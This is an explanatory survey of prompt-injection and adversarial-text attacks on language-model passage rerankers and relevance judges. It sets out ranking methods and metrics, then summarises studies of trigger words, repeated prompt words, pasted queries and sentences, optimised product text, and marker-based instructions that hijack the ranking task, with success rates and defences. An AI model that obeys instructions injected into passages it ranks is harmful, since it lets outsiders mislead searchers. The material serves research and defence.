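# Prompt injection against language-model passage rerankers, from MS MARCO tests to full retrieval pipelines

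## How a language model reranks passages and how injected text can interfere

A reranker is a model that reorders the passages found by a first search step so that the most useful ones come first. Since about 2023, developers of search and question-answering systems have increasingly used large language models as rerankers. These models need no special training for the task, because developers can give them the query and the passages in a prompt with instructions to rank them. The passages often come from outsiders, such as website owners and online sellers, who can add text solely to change the ranking. This is a form of prompt injection.

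### From a query to an answer

Suppose someone types "how long do boiled eggs keep in the fridge" into a search engine that holds nine million passages. Running a language model over all of them would take far too much computation, so search systems usually work in two stages. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes these as a "phase 1" ranker that uses little computation to fetch the top documents and a full model that reranks them in "phase 2".

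The first stage is often BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a passage higher when it contains words from the query, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for passage length. It is fast, but it can miss a relevant passage whose wording differs from the query, such as one that mentions only "hard-cooked" eggs and "refrigeration". This problem is known as the lexical gap (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, *BEIR*, 2021). A dense retriever is designed to reduce it by using a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors in the same space. The search engine then returns the passages nearest to the query. It can compute the passage vectors in advance, which leaves little work at query time.

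Either kind of first stage passes perhaps ten to a hundred candidates to the language model, which reorders them. On an ordinary results page, the reader then sees the top ten. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model called the generator writes an answer from only the top few. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a shopping pipeline in which the reranker receives ten products, the generator receives the best five, and the customer gets three recommendations. The generator never receives a product ranked sixth, so a small change in rank can decide whether a customer hears of it.

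Because there are two stages, it also matters where a test begins. In a frozen-context test, researchers give the altered document directly to the model and assume that retrieval would have found it. In an end-to-end test, they return the altered document to the collection and re-index it, so it must pass through both retrieval and reranking. The two tests can give different results because added text changes the document's words and its vector, which may lower its first-stage score.

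### Four ways to ask for an order

Suppose the first stage returns four candidates for the egg question. Passage A states exactly how long boiled eggs keep. Passage B also answers the question, but in the middle of a long piece about packed lunches. Passage C explains how to boil an egg and never mentions storage. Passage D is a sales listing for a refrigerator, which BM25 retrieved because it matched the word "fridge". The right order is A, B, C, D.

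Pointwise ranking shows the model one passage at a time. In a common version, the software asks the model whether the passage is relevant and reads off the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Four passages take four calls, which can run in parallel, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. The weakness of this method is that scores must be calibrated across calls. If passage A gets 0.8 and passage B gets 0.7, those scores give the right order only if the model's probabilities mean the same thing in both calls. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) consider such calibration very hard to achieve and also unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative judgements.

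In their alternative, pairwise ranking, each prompt contains two passages and the model returns the label of the more relevant one. The order of text in a prompt can affect the output, so Qin and colleagues run each pair twice, with the passages swapped. A passage that wins both times gets one point, and if the two answers conflict, each passage gets half a point. The four candidates form six pairs, which take twelve calls. Correct judgements give A three points, B two, C one and D none. N passages take N² − N calls, or 9,900 for a hundred passages. Sorting algorithms avoid most of these calls. In one variant, the software starts at the bottom of the list, compares neighbours, and swaps them where the model's output contradicts the current order. One pass over four passages needs three comparisons and, if the judgements are right, moves the best passage to the top.

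Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, extended the comparison from two passages to three or more. In setwise ranking, the model sees the whole set and outputs the label of the most relevant passage. Fully ordering four passages takes three calls, which pick the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If the software can read the probability of each label, one call can order the whole set. Zhuang and colleagues use the setwise question inside a sorting algorithm, so that each step settles more than one pair, and stop once they have the top ten. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), a later study of the method, points out that small sets also avoid the prompt-length limits that hinder longer lists.

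Listwise ranking puts all the passages into one prompt and has the model write out their order. In the example, this takes one call, and the model writes four labels. The best-known listwise system is RankGPT, from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). Models that year could not take a hundred passages at once, so RankGPT uses a sliding window. It ranks the last twenty passages, moves up ten places, ranks the twenty there, and repeats until it reaches the top of the list. Each new window includes the best ten passages from the previous one, and ranking a hundred passages takes nine calls. Newer models accept longer prompts, so the window is now optional. In *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024), ranking all hundred passages in one prompt cut the cost of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by about half, because overlapping windows make the model process many passages twice.

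A model that writes out a full ranking can fail in more ways than one that outputs a single label. Qin and colleagues list omitted passages, repeated passages, refusals, and rankings that change with the input order. When they gave a listwise prompt to FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, very few of the outputs were usable.

Zhuang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same models and queries. The table below gives their results for Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, which reordered 100 BM25 candidates for each of the 43 queries in the TREC Deep Learning 2019 set. The last column gives nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results match human relevance grades on a scale from 0 to 1. BM25 alone scores 0.506.

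| Method | Calls per query | Tokens written | Seconds per query | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes/no | 100 | none | 1.5 | 0.650 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 9,900 | 49,500 | 254.9 | 0.713 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 242 | 2,419 | 20.5 | 0.705 |
| Setwise, heapsort, sets of three | 130 | 647 | 9.6 | 0.693 |
| Listwise, written order | 245 | 2,910 | 71.4 | 0.569 |

The poor listwise score is probably due more to the model than to the method. Flan-T5 accepted only 512 tokens of input, so Zhuang and colleagues had to use windows of four passages and go through the list five times. GPT-4 scored 0.756 on the same queries with RankGPT's listwise prompt.

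By late 2026, a general language model with a ranking prompt is one of several options for reranking. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) also describes cross-encoders (models trained to score a query and one passage together), commercial services from companies such as Cohere and Voyage, language models fine-tuned for ranking, and rerankers that write out their reasoning first. The newest option is decision models, which appeared in September 2026 and answer a yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability, without writing any text. The best of them, Perplexity Decider v1.2, reached an average nDCG@10 of 0.540 over six families of test sets, level with the best commercial rerankers in the comparison. It cost $1.27 per thousand queries, against $2.84 for Voyage's model and $5.05 for Cohere's. Decision models still fit the older scheme, since asking one yes/no question per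 passage is pointwise ranking, and asking a multiple-choice question over all the candidates is close to a single large setwise call.

### The test collections

Most research on reranking, and on attacks against it, uses MS MARCO. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) assembled this dataset at Microsoft from about a million real questions submitted to the Bing search engine and 8,841,823 passages from 3.6 million web documents. Bing supplied around ten passages per question, and human editors wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. They did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer, so Bajaj and colleagues warn that the labels are incomplete. Thakur and colleagues count an average of 1.1 relevant passages per query. The labels therefore don't distinguish an irrelevant passage from a good one that the editor happened not to use.

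The TREC Deep Learning query sets repair this for a small number of queries. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its assessors kept the MS MARCO passages, took new queries, and graded many passages for each. NIST started from 200 queries a year and fully judged 43 for the passage task in 2019 and 54 in 2020. The judgements number 9,260 and 11,386, according to Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*, or a little over 200 per query. There are four grades:

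- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage deals only with what the query asks and answers it exactly.
- 2, highly relevant: the passage has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried among other material.
- 1, related: the passage seems to be on the subject but does not answer the query.
- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the query.

Passages A to D in the egg example would be graded 3, 2, 1 and 0. For measures that need a yes or no, TREC counts grade 1 as not relevant, but a grade 1 passage still earns some credit in nDCG.

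For injection research, the grades let an experimenter pick a target that a human assessor has judged to be poor. However, the two years together offer only 97 queries, all from the web-search setting of MS MARCO. The data have also been public for years, and *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* raises the possibility that language models saw such test data in training. Prior exposure could make a model's ranking look better than it otherwise would when no text is injected, but it is much less clear whether it would make the model easier or harder to mislead.

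Thakur and colleagues built BEIR from 18 English datasets covering nine kinds of task, including fact checking, argument retrieval and tweet retrieval, to test search models on material they weren't trained on. Average document length ranges from 11 words in one dataset to 635 in another, compared with 56 for MS MARCO passages. This range is useful for injection tests because the same added text makes up a much larger share of a short document than of a long one. Adding fifty words nearly doubles the length of a typical MS MARCO passage but lengthens a 635-word news article by 8 per cent.

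### What an outsider can change

Prompt injection means steering a language model by placing text in material that the model is supposed to treat as data. In reranking, the added text is called the payload, and the candidate whose position it is meant to change is called the target passage. If the seller of the refrigerator in passage D wanted the listing to outrank the answer in passage A, D would be the target.

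In the usual threat model, the seller controls only the text of D. The query comes from a stranger, the operator chooses the model and writes the prompt, and other people wrote A, B and C. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, the attacked collection differs from the original in exactly one document. Attacks vary in how much access to the system they need. A fixed payload requires no access to the model. Other attacks use a second language model to revise the payload based on the target system's outputs, and some use the target model's internal weights, which few outsiders have.

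Payloads also differ in content. A task-replacing instruction (called decision objective hijacking in the research papers) tells the model to do something other than judge relevance. A criterion-replacing instruction (decision criteria hijacking) keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance. Both have overturned the ranking decisions of several widely used models. Two other kinds of payload need not contain instructions. A reasoning payload gives a step-by-step argument for choosing the target, and a review payload is a first-person account of using and comparing the item.

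Some experiments deliberately go beyond the threat model. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured damage to a whole ranking by adding payloads to every grade-0 candidate in the pool at once. This is a reasonable stress test, but a lone seller could not do it, and the results do not show what one altered page would achieve.

BM25 only counts the words in an injected instruction, but a prompted language model can follow the instruction because it receives the operator's prompt, the query, the passage labels and the passages as a single sequence of tokens. Labels and line breaks mark where each passage starts and stops, but they are tokens too, and nothing in the sequence enforces the boundary. The model has learned to observe it, more or less reliably. The training that enables a model to follow a ranking instruction it has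 never seen before also enables it to follow one inside a passage.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and passage text would leave part of the problem, because a reranker has to consider what a passage contains. The model may legitimately weigh an argument for the passage's relevance or a claim that its product beat the others. Teaching the model to ignore commands in passages would help against fixed instructions but might do little against reasoning and review payloads.

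How much of the ranking a payload can affect depends on the ranking method. With all pairs, D and its payload appear in six of the twelve calls. Even if D wins all six, A still beats B and B still beats C in the others. D then gets three points, A two, B one and C none, so D moves to the top and the rest keep their order. In listwise ranking the single call contains the payload, so any part of the order can shift, including that of A and B. In setwise ranking every call contains the payload until the model selects D. In pointwise ranking the payload can affect only D's own score, which it may still raise. Yin and colleagues left pointwise ranking out of their study of ranker vulnerability because the instructions they tested were aimed at choices between passages, so their results don't directly measure the vulnerability of pointwise rerankers or of decision models that answer one question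 per passage.

### How the studies keep score

Attack success rate is the share of valid trials in which the model switches its choice to the target passage. Yin and colleagues first have the model rank or choose among clean candidates. They then add the payload to a passage that the model did not put first, which becomes the target, and run the model again. The trial is a success if the target now wins the comparison or, in a listwise test, ranks first.

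The attack success rate counts only valid trials, so it excludes those in which the model writes something unusable. If a thousand trials yield 700 readable outputs and 560 successes, the rate is 80 per cent, although the target won in only 56 per cent of all attempts. A high rate also does not by itself show that the payload's meaning caused the successes. Some preferences may flip merely because the passage is longer, and only a comparison with harmless added text can separate the two effects.

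Promotion rate at k is the share of trials in which the target passage ends in the top k positions. It suits pipelines with a cut-off, where every passage ranked above the cut-off enters the generator's prompt regardless of its exact position. *Can It Reach the Generator?* uses such a measure with k set to five and starts its targets at rank six or rank ten. The starting rank affects the result, since a target must rise one place from rank six to reach the top five, but five places from rank ten.

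Both of these measures follow the target. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, scores the whole top of the list. It goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, who wanted to estimate how much relevant material a reader has gained on reaching a given rank. Each result contributes its relevance grade, divided by a discount that grows with its position. In the linear form that appears in *RankSHAP* (2024), the sum over the top k results is

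$$DCG@k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

where *rel* is the grade of the result at rank *j*. The divisors for the first three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2. Dividing the sum by the highest value that any order could reach gives nDCG, so the ideal order always scores 1. For the egg question, with grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, the top three results work out as follows.

| Order | DCG@3 | nDCG@3 |
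|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (ideal) | 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.762 | 1.00 |
| D, A, B, C (worst passage moved to the top) | 0/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 2.893 | 0.61 |
| B, C, D, A (best passage moved to the bottom) | 2/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 2.631 | 0.55 |
| B, A, C, D (second-best moved to the top) | 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.393 | 0.92 |

In the second row, D adds nothing to nDCG at any rank, so the whole loss of 0.39 comes from the passages it displaces. A and B each drop one place, and C falls out of the top three. In the third row, the reader no longer sees the best answer, which lowers nDCG slightly more than putting a useless passage at the top.

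The last row shows how far the measures can diverge. If B was the target, the attack succeeded completely, but the ranking lost only 0.08 because B was already a good passage. If A and B had the same grade, the ranking would have lost nothing. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason to measure ranking quality alongside attack success, because a model can be very easy to sway in comparisons that matter little to the reader.

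Studies may calculate nDCG with different gains, so their scores are not always directly comparable. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) describes two kinds of gain in common use, the linear one above and an exponential one that replaces each grade *g* with 2^*g* − 1, so 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 7, 3, 1 and 0. With exponential gains, the order with D on top scores 0.63, almost the same as before, while the order with A at the bottom falls from 0.55 to 0.39.

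## 2022 to mid-2025: from changed words to injected keywords and queries

The first payloads against neural rankers were single words. Most of these rankers were built on BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes text but does not generate it, so they could not have followed an instruction. Researchers later injected words from a ranker's prompt and, by early 2025, whole queries and unrelated sentences. Almost all of this work tested models that score one passage at a time.

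### Three words at the start of a passage

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, trained BERT to score query-passage pairs and searched for the few words that would move a given passage furthest in the ranking. Because the search used the model's internal weights, it measured how fragile the ranker was, not what a website owner could have done to it. They ran it on 1,200 MS MARCO queries and 200 from ClueWeb09, a collection of full web pages, with 100 candidates per query. They tried to lower the rank of a sample from the top 50 and raise the rank of a sample from the bottom 50.

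On MS MARCO, three well-chosen words at the start of a passage lifted it, on average, from the bottom half into the top three. Three other words sent a high-ranked passage to rank 94 or lower. Random words had much less effect, so added length alone does not explain the result. The longer ClueWeb09 pages were less sensitive, but five words still moved them about 80 per cent of the possible distance in the ranking. On those pages, changes at the start had far more effect than changes elsewhere.

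About half of the words that raised a document came from the query. The others included words for natural disasters, such as "tornadoes", which raised documents for many unrelated queries, while "acceptable" lowered them. Wang and colleagues found that the words that repeatedly raised documents were neither common in the collection nor closely tied to its relevance labels, and they left the cause unexplained. They also looked for one set of words that would work on every query, an early form of fixed payload. One set of five words lowered top-ranked ClueWeb09 pages by 79 places on average.

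The method has not carried over well to newer rerankers. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) tried it on RankZephyr, a listwise reranker built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. Only 0.6 per cent of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100 reached the top ten. However, the words were generated for a smaller ranker, so an attacker with RankZephyr's weights might do better.

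### How the word "true" becomes a score

monoT5, a reranker from 2020, comes between the BERT rankers and today's prompted models. Its developers trained T5, a model that does write text, to answer "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for an irrelevant one. The input contains the query, the passage and a closing label that asks for the verdict, all marked with ordinary English words. As in yes/no pointwise ranking, a passage's score is the probability that the model's next word is "true".

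Text in the passage can shift that probability even if it has nothing to do with the query. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, proposed two ways this might happen. If the passage contains something that looks like a verdict, the model may tend not to contradict it. And if the passage repeats the word "true", the model may become more likely to produce that word next. In their example, the query is about how long fleas live and the passage advertises flea remedies. Repeating "true" in the passage raises the probability from 0.11 to 0.46. To write such a payload, an attacker must know the prompt but needs neither the query nor access to the model's weights.

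For the full test, Parry and colleagues took the top 1,000 BM25 results for the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning queries, altered one passage at a time and reranked with four sizes of monoT5. They tried words from the prompt, synonyms, longer words containing a prompt word, and control words, varying the position and using up to five repetitions. The table shows the average number of places gained on the 2019 queries, with the reported position and number of repetitions for each word and model.

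| Added word | Small | Base (220 million parameters) | Large (770 million) | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant", from the prompt | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "information", a control | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "important", a synonym | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

No word worked on every model size, and the largest model was also affected. The results also count against the first of the two explanations. A control word that does not occur in the prompt had the largest effect. In the base and large models, adding the relevance label with "false" raised passages more than adding it with "true". If the models were following a verdict stated in the passage, "true" would have raised passages more.

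A gain of 64 places is modest in a list of 1,000 entries, and passages near the top moved less than those in the middle. Readers still won't see a passage that climbs from rank 600 to rank 536. The change in nDCG@10 is more informative. When Parry and colleagues altered every non-relevant passage, choosing for each the payload that moved it most, monoT5's score on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67. This loss is small, and no single website owner could carry out the attack that caused it.

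BM25, by contrast, generally ranked passages lower when prompt words were added, because those words do not match the query and make the passage longer. When a summary sentence containing the prompt words, written by a language model, was placed before the passage, the passage rose only two to four places in BM25 and one to three in the base version of monoT5.

### Queries in irrelevant passages, and irrelevant sentences in relevant ones

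In *Illusions of Relevance*, first released in January 2025, Tamber and Lin tested simpler changes that require no knowledge of the prompt. In query injection, the attacker puts the user's query into a passage about something else. For example, the refrigerator seller could paste the egg question into the listing. Keyword injection uses only the query's main words. In sentence injection, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a passage that answers the query well, and the sentence then reaches the reader along with the answer.

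The study used the 97 judged TREC queries from 2019 and 2020 and repeated each test with five random passages or sentences per query. Five dense retrievers ranked the altered passage within the whole MS MARCO collection, and four pointwise rerankers ranked it among the top 100 BM25 results. The study also included two relevance judges, language models that grade passages on TREC's scale from 0 to 3. Researchers mostly use such judges to replace human assessors in evaluations, but the task is close to pointwise ranking.

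The table shows results for some of these models. For the retriever and the rerankers, the first number is the percentage of trials in which the altered passage came first, and the second is the percentage in which it reached the top five. For the judges, the first number is the percentage of passages graded 3, and the second is the percentage graded 2 or 3.

| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Unrelated sentence at start of relevant passage | Unrelated sentence at end of relevant passage |
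|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large, retriever | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| monoT5-base, reranker | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| monoT5-large, reranker | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base, reranker | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 |
| GPT-4o, judge | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 97.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
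| Llama-3.1 8B, judge | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 22.6 / 59.5 | 17.6 / 59.8 |

Each monoT5 model ranked a randomly chosen passage with three copies of the query first in more than a quarter of trials. Even when Tamber and Lin replaced the passage with scrambled words, monoT5-large ranked it first in 39 per cent of trials. Keywords alone had a weaker effect than the full query. Query injection almost never worked on the two judges, though Llama-3.1 gave 22.3 per cent of scrambled passages a grade of at least 2 when the keywords came at the end.

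MS MARCO may make rerankers look safer than they are. With monoT5-large, inserting one copy of the query into a random passage put that passage first in 4 to 5 per cent of trials on the TREC queries. On the BEIR sets SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, the figures were 85.2 and 98.9 per cent. Tamber and Lin suggest this is because the queries in those two sets are claims, and a passage that contains the claim already reads like a statement on the subject. But the rate was also 74.6 per cent on FiQA, a set of financial questions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

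In the sentence-injection tests, the altered passage competes with its unaltered original, which usually still ranks higher. This would explain why the rerankers rarely put the altered version first but often kept it in the top five. The altered passage also still contains the full answer. TREC's definition of grade 2 allows for an answer buried in other material, so GPT-4o was arguably right to give 98 per cent of these passages at least a 2. Giving 53 per cent a 3 is harder to defend, because that grade is for passages dedicated to the query. GPT-4o also gave slightly more 3s when there were two unrelated sentences instead of one. The main risk is that an unrelated message can reach the top of the results because it is in the same passage as a good answer.

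Whether the added sentences were hateful or random made little difference to the rerankers. Tamber and Lin compared passages containing hateful sentences with passages containing random sentences of similar length, and all four rerankers kept the hateful versions in the top five at least as often as the random ones. GPT-4o was somewhat stricter. It gave 41 per cent of the passages with hateful sentences a score of 3, compared with 63 per cent of those with random sentences.

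An attacker can also use a newly written passage instead of copying an existing one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write answers of about 100 words and put an unrelated sentence at the start. The four rerankers placed these passages first in 25 to 54 per cent of trials, compared with at most 7 per cent for altered MS MARCO passages. Tamber and Lin cite the coherence of the generated text as one reason. Another may be that a new passage has no unaltered version to compete with. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave 98.6 per cent of the passages a score of 3, though it was grading its own writing.

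### A classifier and a stricter prompt

Tamber and Lin tried two defences. The first was a classifier that flags altered passages so that the operator can remove them from the collection. They trained two versions on query and keyword injection, adding examples of inserted random MS MARCO sentences for one and inserted hateful sentences for the other.

The version trained on random sentences did well on text similar to its training data. It missed less than 1 per cent of the sentence injections on the TREC queries and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of clean MS MARCO passages, though at that rate it would remove about 106,000 clean passages from a collection of 8.8 million. On TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific articles, it missed 8.9 per cent of the injections. The version trained on hateful sentences generalised less well. It missed 26 per cent of random sentences on the 2019 queries and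 flagged 12.6 per cent of clean passages in FiQA, possibly because their informal, sometimes coarse language resembles the hateful text in its training data.

The second defence was for judges only. Tamber and Lin added two rules to GPT-4o's prompt, telling it to give a 0 to passages with harmful content unrelated to the query and not to give a 3 to passages with random unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with a random sentence that received a 3 fell from 42.5 to 9.8 per cent. The share that received at least a 2 fell only from 96.6 to 89.5 per cent, but the rule did not forbid a 2. For passages with hateful sentences, which were supposed to receive a 0, the share with at least a 2 fell from 76.9 to 16.9 per cent. The stricter prompt also made the grades less accurate overall, as the average distance from the human grades rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

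### Optimised text in product lists

Other studies use an automated search to write the payload and test it on language models that rank short product lists. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) assumed access to the model's internal weights, and their method often produces unreadable strings. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise the payload over many attempts, without access to the ranker's weights. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later tested both methods and reports that the target's average rank out of ten was 3.5 to 5.8 with Kumar and Lakkaraju's method and 2.1 to 4.3 with Pfrommer and colleagues' method. The paper's own method, which uses the weights and aims for fluent text, reached 1.5 to 2.5. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Rank Anything First, which also uses the weights of open models. It reached average ranks of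 2.4 to 5.3 with the products in random order, where a target with no payload should average 5.5.

These results are hard to reconcile. When Xing and colleagues ran StealthRank on products from the same dataset, its average ranks were between 4.3 and 7.3. Kumar and Lakkaraju's older method never did better than 5.6, which by that measure was no better than adding nothing. Xing and colleagues write that the earlier evaluations always put the target last in the list, which could have distorted the results, but Tang and colleagues describe placing it at random in theirs. Each team found its own method the best or close to it, so the rankings of methods deserve some scepticism. Both teams also ran frozen-context tests. In May 2026, Yin and colleagues examined what happens to such added text when retrieval is included.

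### Imitating relevance and giving orders

Some payloads imitate relevance, such as a pasted query or the query words that raised documents in BERT rankers. The ranker scores the text as usual but on misleading evidence, so these payloads can affect any model that compares a query with a text. Other payloads are instructions, which can work as instructions only on a model that follows them. The prompt words that shifted monoT5 don't fit neatly into either group, since they are unrelated to the query and aren't instructions.

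The strongest MS MARCO results for imitation come from Bigdeli and colleagues. They trained a language model, CRAFT, to write one sentence that borrows vocabulary from the query and from high-ranked passages without repeating the query or answering it. The sentence adds about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the passage. They compared CRAFT with older methods on 200 MS MARCO queries. For each query, five target passages started between ranks 51 and 100, and five more came from the bottom of a list of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of targets that reached the top ten with MiniLM, the small cross-encoder that CRAFT was trained against, and with RankZephyr.

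| Change to the passage | MiniLM, from ranks 51–100 | MiniLM, from the bottom | RankZephyr, from ranks 51–100 | RankZephyr, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by synonyms (PRADA) | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trigger words at the start (the 2022 BERT method) | 12.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A sentence linking passage and query (IDEM) | 32.1 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| A sentence written by CRAFT | 44.5 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 5.6 |

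Whole sentences transferred to the language-model reranker much better than isolated words did, perhaps because the words exploit quirks of one model while the sentences add something that most rankers treat as evidence of relevance. Every method was still less effective against RankZephyr than against MiniLM.

Two details of the design favour CRAFT. First, Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained model needs no further contact with the ranker, but in their tests they had the ranker score several versions of each passage and kept the best one. Second, they chose targets by rank rather than by human grade, so a passage at rank 60 may already be fairly relevant, and moving it into the top ten may do the reader little harm. Targets from the bottom of the list are safer evidence, and only 5.6 per cent of those reached RankZephyr's top ten.

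The best source for a direct comparison of the two kinds of payload is a study of relevance judges, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026). Vo, Sanderson and colleagues added either query text or an instruction to passages from the 2022 TREC Deep Learning track. They did this in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The judges were two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. The main measure was the false-positive rate, which is how often a judge rated a passage higher than human assessors had.

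In English, the instruction had a far stronger effect than the query text. GPT-OSS had a false-positive rate of 22 per cent on clean passages, 27 per cent with the query text and 69 per cent with the instruction. For Qwen3, the rates were 26, 38 and 54 per cent. In the other languages, the instruction clearly beat the query text with GPT-OSS only in Russian, at 38 against 30 per cent, and had no visible effect in Swahili. With Qwen3, the instruction was at least as strong as the query text in all eight languages, and was stronger in Russian, at 62 per cent, than in English. The effect of the query text was smaller but varied less between languages, with rates of 25 to 31 per cent for GPT-OSS and 30 to 38 per cent for Qwen3. The smallest of these differences mean little, because Vo and colleagues give clean rates of 19 and 23 per cent elsewhere in the paper.

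Vo and colleagues then added PromptArmor, a filter in which a language model finds and deletes injected text before the judge sees the passage. The English instruction's rate with GPT-OSS fell from 69 to 25 per cent, and the Russian instruction's rate with Qwen3 fell from 62 to 28 per cent. They report that the standard filter missed most query text, because a passage that contains the words of a query does not look like an attack. A version told to look for such text removed nearly all of it, but some reworded queries still got through. The highest rate after filtering was 35 per cent, for Qwen3 with English text that reads like a natural passage but is irrelevant to the query. It is unclear how much of that rate is due to the payload. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate text, and Vo and colleagues give no false-positive rates for clean passages after filtering.

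## September 2025: fixed instructions overturn ranking decisions

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two short instructions on language models that compare passages. The instructions do not depend on the query and were written without automated search or access to a model's weights. Even so, each of the eight models in the main experiment switched to the altered passage in more than 90 per cent of trials in at least one setting.

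### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Both payloads use a marker, a distinctive string that the attacker places in the target passage. The task-replacing instruction tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker. In the egg example, a model that obeyed would output the label of the marked passage without comparing the answer about boiled eggs with the refrigerator listing. The criterion-replacing instruction keeps the ranking task but defines the marked passage as the most relevant one, whatever its content.

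A model that follows the injected instruction picks the same passage in both cases, but the task-replacing instruction also sets the answer's format. Its pairwise version requires one of two letters, which helps the attacker only if the ranker labels its passages that way. Software written to parse an order of four passages may fail to read a single letter. The attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the ranker's output format, which Qian and colleagues call a grey-box assumption. They describe this payload as an extreme proof of concept with limited applicability.

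The instruction that replaces the ranking criterion does not specify an output format, so the model can follow the operator's format and still choose the target. Qian and colleagues call this attack fully black-box and consider it the more practical threat.

### How a trial works

The passages come from the TREC Deep Learning sets of 2019 and 2020. In the pairwise test, Qian and colleagues paired a grade-3 passage with a lower-graded one. With passages A and D from the egg example, the model would first choose A from the clean pair. The trial would succeed if the model switched to D after the payload was added to the end of D.

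The setwise and listwise tests used four passages. Each combination of model, ranking method, payload and query set had up to 4,096 trials.

The published descriptions disagree on some details. According to the paper's appendix, the listwise target is the passage with the lowest human grade. Yin and colleagues repeated the study in February 2026 using the released code, and they describe a target drawn from the passages the model did not choose. They also report that the code shuffles the sets of four and presents each pair in both orders. For setwise ranking, the appendix describes altering every grade-0 passage among the top 100 at once, which is a much stronger attack than altering one passage in four. Yin and colleagues' account is probably the better guide to the success rates below because it is based on the code.

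### Results by model and ranking method

The table shows the percentage attack success rate on the 2019 queries. The first number in each cell is for the task-replacing instruction and the second is for the criterion-replacing one.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 / 3.1 | 92.1 / 69.4 | 16.3 / 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 / 26.8 | 71.6 / 61.7 | 20.0 / 28.6 |
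| Qwen3-14B | 85.3 / 98.2 | 91.3 / 96.9 | 49.1 / 93.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4 / 95.1 | 92.1 / 96.7 | 52.0 / 97.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0 / 91.6 | 95.6 / 91.2 | 45.3 / 96.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6 / 71.0 | 97.7 / 91.4 | 94.9 / 97.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 / >99.9 | 97.2 / 99.9 | 78.9 / >99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 / 100.0 | 98.3 / >99.9 | 59.3 / 99.9 |

In pairwise ranking, the task-replacing instruction did at least as well as the criterion-replacing one with six of the eight models. In listwise ranking, the criterion-replacing instruction did better with all eight, and GPT-4.1-mini put the target first in 4,091 of 4,096 trials. The task-replacing instruction's low listwise rates are less reliable because Yin and colleagues later found an error in that version of the prompt.

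Qian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The criterion-replacing results for Qwen3 mostly fit this, as the pairwise rate rises from 3 per cent in the smallest model to 98 and 95 per cent in the two largest. But in the same test, Gemma-3's rate falls from 92 per cent at 12 billion parameters to 71 per cent at 27 billion. With the task-replacing instruction, the smallest Qwen3 model is already at 99.8 per cent, so the rate can hardly rise in larger models.

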